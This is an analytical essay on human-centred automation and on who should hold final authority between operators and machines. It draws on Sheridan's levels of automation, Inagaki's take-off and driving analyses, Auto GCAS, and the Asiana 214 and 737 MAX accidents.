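The tenth meaning might resolve these conflicts if designers stated exactly what they wanted from a system. They could then judge every arrangement by that standard and choose the best one, whoever ended up with the authority. Sheridan objects only briefly, wishing that designers always had explicit objectives.

Suppose an airport can choose between two ways of sharing work between controllers and computers. The faster way delays each flight by an average of two minutes and leads to one near-collision per million flights. The slower way delays each flight by an average of four minutes and leads to one near-collision per two million flights. Over a million flights, the slower way adds two million minutes of delay and prevents half a near-collision on average. It is better only if preventing one near-collision matters more than avoiding four million minutes of delay.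 Airlines, passengers and regulators could disagree about that, and the airport may choose without asking them.

Even with an agreed answer, the designers would need reliable probabilities. The National Research Council panel advised great caution with reliability figures such as 0.997. These are estimates of an average, and they are very uncertain when failures are rare. They also leave out failures that nobody imagined, such as a construction worker with a digger cutting the power supply of New York's approach control centre. The reliability of people and of software is particularly hard to estimate.

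Designers can sometimes do without exact figures. The panel describes a 1981 study of nuclear safety in which Hall and colleagues assumed a set of human error rates, then repeated their calculation with those rates multiplied by different factors to see where human error made a large difference and where it hardly mattered. Designers can use this method to compare designs, but someone must still decide how much delay to accept to prevent a near-collision.

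When goals are hard to state, a person may have to weigh them case by case. According to Andrew, *Humans and Automation* would let a human take over, among other situations, when a system cannot meet all its goals and someone must set priorities by essentially human criteria. Sheridan's doubt about the tenth meaning is therefore a reason to accept the half of the third meaning that keeps a person in the decision loop. This reason holds even if computers calculate and perceive better than people, because they still need a goal. Sheridan makes a related point by citing Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, in which the computer, like the Golem of Jewish tradition, does what people program it to do, which may not be what they want.

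A weakness of this argument is that if nobody can state the objectives, it is hard to show that the person in the loop has chosen well. An operator may favour speed on Monday and caution on Tuesday for no good reason, and this inconsistency is hard to criticise without a standard.

The 1998 panel partly avoided this problem by describing human-centred automation mainly as a procedure. It recommended that designers choose what to automate based on human strengths and weaknesses, involve users and human factors specialists in development, test the tools in careful simulations with people in the loop, introduce them gradually and respond quickly to problems. A team can follow these steps without a complete list of objectives, because users and experiments will reveal some that were missed. But the procedure does not settle what to do if, for example, controllers prefer a tool that makes them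 slower.

The panel also gave one substantive rule, which was to automate decisions less when their consequences are more uncertain. A computer might automatically hand an aircraft over to the next controller, because the result is predictable and the risk fairly low. An instruction to the aircraft has less certain effects, since the pilot may be unable to follow it or follow it incorrectly.

### Asiana 214

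Sheridan discussed the loop again in a 2014 article for the air safety magazine *HindSight*, under the heading "Stay in the loop or not?" He wrote that pilots, controllers and researchers had argued about this for years, but that they were really arguing about which level of automation to use, which is not a binary choice. His scale in the article had nine levels, one fewer than in 1978, because he left out the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the human.

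His main example was Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after its crew failed to notice that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling the speed. The pilot had chosen an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend, but it began a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude the crew had selected. Pulling the thrust levers back to idle then put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD. The pilot lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost height and then speed. The crew tried to climb away at 100 feet but failed, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage hit the seawall in front of the runway.

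By several of the ten meanings, this cockpit was human-centred. The pilots supervised the automation, had the authority to disconnect it, and could have read the airspeed from their instruments. The pilot was still in the control loop for pitch, which he was controlling by hand. But speed was a separate loop, and once the throttle was in HOLD, neither the pilots nor the automation was controlling it.

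The accident report blamed expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, which Sheridan considered interconnected. One remedy was to train pilots better in the throttle's modes and the logic that activates them, and to have them follow procedures more closely. But he also asked whether some systems were too complex for busy people to understand and use with confidence, especially when they rarely needed the function in question. Some people also take much longer than average to work out what is happening, particularly under stress, so a design that leaves enough time for the average pilot will leave too little for others.

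Sheridan foresaw the same difficulty for air traffic controllers. Their workstations were getting decision aids at levels 2 to 5, and there was pressure to let automation look for possible collisions and call the controller only when it found one. He doubted that the controller would always have time then to drop another task, look at the screen, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft.

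### Intermediate levels

Sheridan took much of the research to imply that a level between full automation and full human control works best. Removing people from the decision loop could reduce their situation awareness, make them complacent and over-reliant, and distribute their workload unevenly. Full manual control would give up what automation does well.

A general preference for intermediate levels of automation is reasonable, but it gives designers little help with a particular function. The computer that stabilises an unstable fighter has to act without waiting for approval, so an intermediate level would be fatal there. The preference makes more sense for a whole job, in which a computer might do the stabilising while a person chooses the destination. But an intermediate arrangement has more boundaries between human and machine than either extreme, and the crew can lose track of who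 is doing what at each of them. Asiana 214 crashed while the pilot was controlling pitch and the automatic throttle was supposedly controlling speed.

This advice also conflicts somewhat with the history of the scale. Critics found the 1978 levels unhelpful for design, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, answers by pointing out that the levels were never intended for that purpose in the original report. If the levels only describe the options, choosing the best one requires evidence about the particular task.

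The level of automation can also change during operation. Sheridan distinguished adaptive automation, which adjusts itself in response to measurements such as speed or traffic density, from adaptable automation, which a person has to adjust. Aviation used almost only the adaptable kind. Computer specialists kept pressing for smarter, more adaptive systems, and Sheridan could see their value when a pilot was overloaded or had only a short, well-defined time to act. The automation could then take over, at least to "buy time" for the pilot to recover. But nobody had a quick and reliable way to measure workload, and he was unsure whether designers could define such emergencies well enough in advance.

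### Authority and responsibility

None of the ten meanings concerns who is responsible for the result, although Billings had begun his argument with the pilot's responsibility. Sheridan took up this question at the end of the 2014 article. When hardware fails, investigators can usually detect the fault and blame the people who designed, installed or maintained the equipment. More often the situation is unclear, because the weather or traffic may have been unusual, the programmers may not have planned for those exact conditions, or the operators may have slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing or could do.

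Sheridan advised pilots and controllers to know in advance how to get back in the loop and how long this would take, because people need time to regain control after switching the automation off. He also advised them to complain if they could not understand a system's logic or if the training was poor.

Sheridan also wanted system developers to adopt a clear policy on who has authority and who has responsibility. For Asiana 214, such a policy would have had to specify who was responsible for the speed after the throttle entered HOLD, and whether the automation could override the position of the levers to add thrust. Sheridan did not draft a policy, and he left open how long a machine should wait for a person before "seizing control".

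## 1997–2020: Who should have the final say, human or machine

How long a machine should wait before seizing control is hard to say for a whole job, because a computer may do one part of it reliably and another part badly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore applied the levels of automation separately to four stages of a task:

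1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision
4. carrying the decision out

The level of automation can differ widely between the stages of a single device's work. An airliner's collision-avoidance system detects other aircraft and works out which ones are a threat without help from the crew. Inagaki puts its decision stage at level 4, because it suggests one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and pilots may disregard the suggestion if they are sure it is wrong. Pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, since the system is not connected to the controls.

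Even the first stage can involve a choice about what people should know. The designers of some aircraft have delayed the fire bell during take-off, though the pilots still decide how to respond to a fire. The sensors may detect an engine fire at once, but the bell stays silent until, for example, the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after it has passed the speed at which the crew must commit to flying.

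### Choosing a level for each stage

In the 2000 model, designers choose a provisional level of automation for each stage, then assess how it would affect people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the level would cause problems, they change it. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do.

This order guards against the problem Bainbridge described. Designers who began with reliability might approve a computer that almost never failed, even if it left the operator unable to take over when it did. But the model gives no rule for how much situation awareness to give up for a lighter workload, so two teams could follow the same steps and choose different levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex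 systems.

Air traffic control was an early test case. The National Research Council attributed the pressure to automate it to the need for more safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology, and the wish to support controllers. Efficiency could include cutting staff. In its 1997 report, the council also noted that members of a House aviation subcommittee worried that automation would marginalise controllers and leave them less able to act as a backup. When equipment failed, controllers kept flights safe by reducing the number of aircraft in the air. A centre that used automation to handle more traffic would have more aircraft to deal with when the automation stopped.

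Take two aircraft at the same altitude whose paths cross at a right angle. One is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point, the other is 44 miles away, and both fly 8 miles a minute. They will be closest after 5.25 minutes, when each is 2 miles from the crossing point and the distance between them is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 miles

The usual minimum on such routes is 5 miles, so someone has to change a flight path. The table follows this case through the four stages. The last column gives the model's proposed levels for air traffic control, as Inagaki reproduces them.

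| Stage | In this case | Proposed level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar finds both aircraft | High, if the automation is reliable |
| Analysing it | A computer predicts the 2.8-mile gap | High, if the automation is reliable |
| Selecting a decision | Someone chooses which aircraft to turn, slow or climb | High for low-risk functions, low for high-risk ones |
| Carrying it out | Someone sends the instruction, and the aircraft changes course | Lower where a computer makes high-risk decisions |

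The entry for the last stage provides a second safeguard, because a person who must still carry out a computer's risky decision has a chance to notice that it is wrong. The council's committee was stricter about the third stage and wanted controllers to make nearly all the decisions.

This division gives controllers less authority than it seems to. If the computer misses a conflict between two aircraft, a controller who relies on it will see no reason to use their authority to turn either one. The requirement that the information stages be reliable therefore matters as much as the limit on automated decisions.

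### Where human authority ends on the scale

Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, objected to treating human final authority as a fixed principle. He argues that the principle holds only up to level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts if the human approves. From level 6 upward, starting with a computer that acts unless the human vetoes it in time, he argues that the design violates human-centred automation as Billings and Woods understood it.

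The line is less clear if final authority means the power to overrule the other. At level 6, a person with a working veto and enough time to use it still has that power, but is no longer guaranteed that the machine will wait for a human decision. Whether silence should stop the machine or let it act depends on whether people are more likely to be silent because they disagree or because they have not noticed, are overloaded or are unconscious.

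A machine can also act without permission and still serve the pilot's purpose. In 1995, a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali in Colombia when the crew got a warning that they were flying towards the ground. They immediately tried to climb, but they had earlier extended the speed brakes, panels that help an aircraft slow down and descend, and forgot to retract them. Inagaki argues that an automatic system could have prevented the crash by retracting the brakes when the pilots applied maximum thrust. A pilot would hardly want maximum thrust with the speed brakes extended, so the thrust setting would have been good evidence that the crew intended to climb.

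At Nagoya, the year before Cali, the autopilot had acted on a go-around command that the first officer gave by accident. Computers can help people carry out their intentions only if they have the right information about those intentions, and at Cali the evidence of what the pilots intended happened to be unusually clear.

### The rejected take-off

Inagaki thought that only experiments, simulations and mathematics could settle the question of authority. Between 1997 and 2000, he published a mathematical analysis of an engine failure during take-off. The crew must either stop on the runway or continue the take-off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below the take-off decision speed, V1, and otherwise to continue. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions.

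The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide whether to stop, and begin to slow down. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers about 144 metres of runway in two seconds.

Inagaki's model rests on three assumptions:

- The sensor that detects engine failures can give a false alert.
- The pilot may misunderstand the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, or may hesitate to say whether the alert is true.
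- Wrong or late decisions have costs, which vary with the situation.

He then compared the expected loss, meaning the average loss weighted by probability, once an alert had sounded. He found that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to a human. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

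The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and do not come from Inagaki. A computer stops the aircraft on every alert, 5 percent of alerts are false, and each needless stop costs 10 units. The computer's expected loss per alert is

0.05 × 10 = 0.5

The pilot recognises and rejects every false alert but hesitates on 10 percent of alerts, with a loss of *C* each time. The pilot's expected loss is 0.1 × *C* and the computer's is 0.5, so the computer does better when *C* exceeds 5. Far below V1, hesitation uses up some runway but leaves plenty, and *C* might be 1. The pilot's expected loss is then 0.1, a fifth of the computer's. Near V1, the same hesitation could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. If *C* is 40, the pilot's expected loss is 4, eight times the computer's.

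More generally, if a share *f* of alerts is false, a needless stop costs *D*, and the pilot hesitates on a share *h* of alerts, the computer is better when

C > f × D / h

If the sensor gives false alerts 20 percent of the time, the harm from hesitation must exceed 20, rather than 5, before the computer should decide. A pilot who never hesitates should always decide. A needless stop also becomes more harmful near V1, because braking from high speed is dangerous. If that harm rises from 10 to 100, the threshold for hesitation rises from 5 to 50, and the computer might lose its advantage. The case for the computer near V1 therefore depends on the harm from hesitation rising faster than the harm from a needless stop.

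Designers can also make the decision easier for the pilot. In the cockpits Inagaki describes, the crew see the message "Engine failure" and must work out that it means stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki's analysis showed that pilots could keep authority throughout only if designers changed the display to help with the decision itself, for instance by showing "Go" or "Abort". He then tested the idea in a 1999 experiment with Takae and Moray. Better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass between person and computer.

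A "Go" or "Abort" message already moves much of the decision to the computer, since a pilot with one second left can do little except obey it. The experiment is therefore evidence that giving someone advice and formal authority may not be enough in a very short emergency. It does not show what happens when the data are wrong. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, so an incorrect weight in the computer could both transfer authority at the wrong moment and make the decision wrong.

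### Letting authority move

Automation that passes authority back and forth during a take-off is adaptive rather than adaptable, because the system makes the switch without waiting for the pilot. Inagaki traces the adaptive kind to a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. Researchers there found cases in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. William Rouse, a pioneer of the approach, asked why designers should permanently assign a task to the pilot or the computer when either could do it acceptably.

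Rouse also gave the main argument for letting the computer start the change. People need help most when they are overloaded, but that is when they have the least attention left to ask for it and give instructions. Someone with enough spare capacity to manage the aid could probably do the task without it.

Designers have three broad ways of deciding when the computer should step in. It can respond to a defined event, such as an incoming missile. It can respond to measurements of the operator, such as heart rate, pupil size or performance. Or it can use a model to predict when the operator will have too much to do. Events are the easiest to detect, but the same event may overload one person and not another. Measurements reflect how each operator is coping, but some people do not want to wear sensors all day, and performance may drop only after help was needed. Models can give earlier warning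 if they are accurate.

A human can keep authority even when an event triggers automation. In the Aegis naval defence system, one mode automates weapon delivery but leaves an operator to press the fire button. Another mode carries out the ship's defensive actions without human input when an attack leaves too little time for a person to act.

Inagaki reviews several laboratory comparisons with mixed results. In a 1991 experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose whether to automate a separate tracking task. A 1993 comparison found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the switch. But Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that tired people were less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to use it, and a 1994 study suggested that human control of the switch might be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly. This pattern fits Rouse's argument. People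 seem able to manage the switch when they have attention to spare, but less able when they most need help.

Who should have the final say also depends on what designers want to minimise, as a simulation of a nuclear emergency shows. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled operators and automation shutting off the flow through a pipe after a tube had ruptured in a steam generator, and compared automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time, and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. Level 5, the only one of the three that required human approval, was best on neither measure. The operators were simulated, so the result depends on how well the software represented people.

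Adaptive automation can also return work to an operator who has too little to do, which may keep manual skill and awareness from fading. But when Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, they found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

A more serious difficulty is that the operator has to know who is doing what. Inagaki gives the example of a car whose cruise control keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. A third car cuts in between them. If the sensors miss the third car but the driver believes the system is following it, the driver may wait for braking that never comes. A fixed division of work can produce the same confusion, but adaptive automation gives people more changes to keep track of. Designers could have the operator tell the computer about every plan, but this adds work for someone who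 may already be overloaded. A computer that predicts the operator's plans adds no work, but a wrong prediction can surprise the operator.

### Warning the driver or taking the wheel

In 2012, Inagaki and Sheridan used probability theory to defend some transfers of authority initiated by the machine. They argued that it may be unwise to hold people responsible just because they had full authority, if they had too little time to use it. Billings had reasoned that pilots must be in command because they are responsible, but giving them command or blame does little for safety when an emergency is too short for a human to make a decision.

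Their first case is a driver who does not brake when the car ahead suddenly slows down. A computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes. Either way, it must first recognise the danger and recognise that the driver is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if the driver then responds:

P(prevented by warning) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

Automatic braking removes the last factor. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning prevents the accident 75 percent of the time and automatic braking 94 percent. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, automatic braking never does worse than a warning on this measure, provided the sensors are equally good and the brakes work.

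The second case is a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. A computer might infer the plan from the driver's repeated glances at the side mirror. It could then warn the driver, block the steering, or stiffen the wheel so that the driver has to push harder. Inagaki and Sheridan call blocking the steering hard protection and stiffening the wheel soft protection, much like the limits that Airbus and Boeing chose for their aircraft. Hard protection prevents the most accidents in their model, again because it does not depend on the driver's response.

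The equations do not settle whether a machine should act, because they treat dangerous and safe situations separately and leave out how common each is. If only one of 10,000 occasions on which a driver is not braking is dangerous, and the computer mistakes 1 percent of safe situations for dangerous ones, automatic braking prevents about 0.19 more accidents than warnings do, with the other values as before. But it also stops the car needlessly about 99 times, which could cause several rear-end collisions, while the same number of false warnings would be a nuisance.

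Inagaki and Sheridan recognise this danger and suggest that a computer could reduce false alarms by waiting as long as possible to gather more information. Waiting helps automatic braking more than it helps a warning, which has to come early, when the evidence is weaker, to give the driver time to react. An automatic action can wait until the danger is nearly certain, and this is perhaps their best argument for machine authority.

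In Inagaki's earlier driving-simulator experiments with Itoh and Nagai, warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action because some drivers disregarded them, even though the computer made no mistakes. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked lane changes, although it worked better than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. As a compromise, they propose soft protection, which lets the driver take back authority.

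The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so on a strict reading a driver could not legally leave even two seconds of braking to a computer. Inagaki and Sheridan considered automatic action indispensable for preventing some accidents. Their analysis supports this view when sensing is very good and needless intervention does little harm.

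### Pulling up for the pilot

Fighter aircraft come close to meeting both conditions. A pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness, and one concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground without losing control of the aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not act.

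According to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), the F-16's collision avoidance system uses the aircraft's speed, heading and terrain data to assess the risk, and alerts the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, the system changes the aircraft's altitude. Inagaki places an earlier version at level 6 and adds that the computer does not step in further if the pilot pulls up hard enough. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system.

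A fighter that dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. A pilot who needs two seconds to react must get the warning at least 250 metres above the height at which a computer would have to start the same recovery. A system that relied on warnings alone would therefore interrupt many low passes that the pilot was flying safely. A computer that can act at the last moment leaves the pilot more freedom until then.

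An unconscious pilot also cannot give the approval that level 5 requires, so the aircraft would hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out in an F-16 and survived because of the system. A conscious pilot keeps the final say through the override, and the system overrules no decision when the pilot is unconscious.

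Air Force Magazine reports that the US Air Force began installing the system in September 2014 and that it saved two pilots within four months. In the latest count, reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the manufacturer says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Navy is also going to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

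These saves are persuasive because each aircraft would probably have crashed within seconds. They don't show how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to intervene. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98 percent of fatal flights into the ground. Testing that figure would also require counting the crashes the system did not prevent. The system may also offer little protection when the aircraft's own computers fail. Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for faster installation after an F-16V disappeared in January 2026, but Taiwan's air force said a computer failure might have caused that crash.

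### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had an automatic system that could also move the nose without a pilot's command. The aircraft's engines were larger and sat further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added this software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle at which the air met the wing.

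On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the aircraft's angle was normal. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down movements of the tailplane on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

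Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that pilots would recognise any unwanted movement of the tailplane within seconds and follow a procedure they already knew, which ended with using two switches to cut power to the tailplane's motor. A different crew had used the switches on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. The Lion Air captain had the same authority to cut the power, but had to work out what was happening while the faulty sensor also set off other warnings.

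Even an informed crew needs enough time and strength to carry out a procedure. Boeing had told airlines about the problem and the switches before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew used the switches to cut electric power to the tailplane, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tailplane's wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

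Auto GCAS and MCAS both acted without waiting for approval, so letting a machine act first cannot by itself explain why their records differ. In terms of the take-off example, the main difference was how much harm a needless action could do. If Auto GCAS misjudges the terrain, it usually takes a fighter away from the ground, whereas MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground when it acted on a false reading soon after take-off. Boeing made that mistake more likely by relying on a single sensor, and let the software repeat it.

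Inagaki's own argument allows for this reply. He lists hardware faults, software errors and bad data as reasons a computer with authority may fail, and points out that operators may then have to watch it constantly. Machine authority can relieve a pilot of a decision that must be made faster than a person can make it, but if the sensing is unreliable, the pilot has another machine to monitor and perhaps counteract. The pilot also needs to know that the machine exists, what sets it off and how to stop it.

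When the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required changes that addressed much of this objection. The revised software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and its action is limited so that the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. Pilots also had to train on the revised software in a simulator before flying the aircraft.

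## 2002–2020: Objections to dividing work between people and machines

The changes to the 737 MAX's software altered how work was divided between the pilots and the computer, while the new simulator training helped the pilots work with the computer however the work was divided. Since 1963, a series of critics has argued that designers think too much about how to divide work between people and machines and too little about how the two cooperate.

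### Comparing people with machines

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan reviewed the results of the Fitts list. Swain and Wohl had recently concluded that engineers still had no adequate systematic method for allocating functions, and that ten years of research had brought them no closer to one. Jordan thought the engineers had failed because people and machines are complementary and cannot be compared. To compare them, an engineer has to describe both in the same terms, such as speed, force or errors per thousand operations, and these terms suit machines. If an engineer can describe a person's job completely in these terms, someone can probably build a machine to do it, so the comparison tends to end with a machine replacing the person.

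*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an article on Sidney Dekker's website, applies a similar criticism to the whole discipline. Fitts's main remedies for human weakness were training, design and automation. The article argues that engineers wanted these remedies partly to make people as reliable as the machines they were measured against.

Sheridan accepted only part of this argument. He kept the facts about what people and machines each do well, which are hard to do without. A pilot and an autopilot can both hold an altitude, and an airline can measure which drifts less. Jordan's objection is stronger when the result depends on what the two do together, because their separate scores may not predict their joint performance.

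Designers also lacked the data that allocation methods required. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 complaint that these methods presumed large quantities of data on human performance, calibrated to the specific conditions of a new design. It is hard to see how anyone could collect such data before the design exists. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress on the allocation problem more than 60 years after engineers had recognised it.

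At a 1997 meeting of human factors specialists, Sheridan chaired a debate on the motion that allocating functions "can never be done on a rational basis". Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for the motion, and Peter Hancock and David Woods spoke against it (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998, *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*). Five years later, Woods co-wrote one of the best-known attacks on allocation methods. He may have opposed the motion only because the debate needed someone to, but the two positions are compatible, because a designer can have good reasons for giving a task to a person even if no list could have produced the decision.

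### Automation creates new work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) attack lists like Fitts's, nicknamed "MABA-MABA" for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, whereas such lists treat it as substitution. If a machine takes over four of a job's ten functions, the lists imply that the person keeps the other six unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that those six change and that the person also takes on new functions, such as instructing the machine and working out what it is doing.

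Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reprint a comparison of what designers expected from automation and what they got:

- Designers expected to free the operator's attention, but operators had more activities to keep track of.
- They expected operators to need less knowledge, but operators needed new knowledge and sometimes no longer had enough context to make decisions.
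- They expected more flexibility, but the extra features and modes produced new kinds of error.

The comparison comes from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, Woods and Billings, so Billings himself contributed to this criticism. Critics of the lists can still want a human in command. Dekker, who had been Billings's research assistant, restated Billings's principles with approval in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, a 2014 article for air traffic controllers. He recalls how Billings objected to Free Flight, a plan to let aircraft choose more of their own routes. Its supporters accepted that controllers would be unable to detect every conflict and would have to rely on automation. Billings replied that controllers would still bear the blame, so they must keep full authority.

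New work can appear even when automation succeeds. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. Suppose a controller handles ten aircraft every half hour and spends two minutes on each, 20 minutes of work in all. New software cuts the time per aircraft to one minute. The controller could have 20 minutes to spare, but a manager might send 20 aircraft instead, leaving the controller as busy as before. If the software then stopped, the controller would have 40 minutes of work to do every half hour.

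Dekker and Woods are right that a simple count of functions misses these effects. But the new work is not always worse than the old, and some machines, such as household thermostats, replace human work with few side effects. Dekker and Woods also want designers to ask how people and automation can "get along together", which is a sensible question but too vague to help an engineer decide what to build.

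### Two meanings of autonomy

Bradshaw and colleagues divide "autonomy" into self-sufficiency, which is how much a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them. Because a failure would have been so costly, a large team of engineers controlled them in detail, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine act freely in situations it cannot handle.

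The ten-level scale deals mainly with self-directedness. At level 5 the computer needs approval, whether it is nearly always right or usually wrong. Even a capable machine with the right amount of freedom can cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or will do next.

Advice to the US Department of Defense prompted their article. In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics recommended that the department abandon its debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. In the passages that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the task force calls attempts to turn the levels into plans for developing new systems "unproductive". A mission consists of many functions that change and overlap, and people and computers may divide each one differently at any given moment. No single level describes a drone that holds its altitude unaided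 while a person chooses where to point the camera and the person and drone plan the route together.

This argument is strong against assigning a level to a whole vehicle, but weaker against Sheridan and Verplank's original scale, which they presented for one elementary decision. The task force said that people had often misinterpreted the scale. Bradshaw and colleagues go further, arguing that the levels are not consistently ordered, do not address teamwork, and give software engineers too little guidance.

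### Interdependence analysis of a valve

In 2011, Matthew Johnson and colleagues complained that even approaches meant to make machines more like teammates relied on levels of autonomy. In 2017, Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed that designers use interdependence analysis instead. The designer breaks a task into steps and lists what each step requires. For each requirement, the designer rates how well one party could meet it and whether another could help. Help may be essential, or may only make the work faster or more reliable. The designer then uses these ratings to work out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct.

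The ratings below are invented for the example of the leaking pipe on the seabed. They cover only the arrangement in which the computer performs each step and the operator helps. A full analysis would also cover the reverse.

| Step | How well the computer can do it | How the operator can help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right valve | Alone, but it sometimes picks the wrong one | By making the choice more reliable | A picture with the chosen valve marked, and a way to point to another |
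| Line up the gripper | Alone, but a strong current can upset it | By making the grip more reliable | A view of the gripper, and a way to adjust it |
| Turn the valve | Alone and reliably | Hardly at all, because of the signal delay | A stop command |
| Confirm that the leak has stopped | Only with help, because a jammed valve feels like a closed one | By interpreting the pressure, which is essential | A pressure reading before the vehicle leaves |

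On the ten-level scale, a designer might put this job at level 5 and have the operator approve it at the start. The table shows that this approval would not help with the last step, where the computer most needs the operator.

It also shows why two designs at level 5 can perform differently. Suppose the computer alone finds the right valve 90 percent of the time and the operator alone 95 percent. A designer who compares them would give the task to the operator. But suppose the operator looks at the computer's marked picture, corrects 80 percent of its wrong choices and never rejects a right one. Together they succeed in

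0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98

or 98 percent of cases, which is better than either does alone. If the screen only asks whether to close "the valve", the operator has no way to spot a wrong choice, and they succeed 90 percent of the time. The operator would then have done better without the computer.

The method's ratings depend on the designers' judgement, much as the Fitts list did, but they concern one task and the designers can test them. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of steps. If either party can perform every step, there are 16 ways to divide four steps and 1,024 ways to divide ten. The method also does not determine who should prevail if the operator points to one valve and the computer has strong evidence for another.

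### Human control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also objects that the scale runs along a single line from full human control to full automation, which makes it seem that designers can add automation only by taking control away from people. He admits that his own textbooks repeated this idea. He now puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

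One of his examples is a phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaky hands, while the user sees a preview of the picture. If the camera focuses on a nearby bush, the user can refocus by touching the person behind it on the screen.

He also describes four ways to give painkillers to a patient after surgery:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
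| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a simple lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine chooses a suitable dose, prevents overdoses and explains the limits |

A pain-relief pump's sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels, so the patient has information that the machine lacks. This is a better reason for keeping a person in the loop than a general belief in human judgement. Shneiderman also proposes that a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps, deal with failures and collect data for the next design.

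Shneiderman does not recommend high levels of both human control and automation in every case. An airbag has to act before a person could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation, such as MCAS on the 737 MAX, and excessive human control. To prevent excessive human control, designers use interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions. For example, pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

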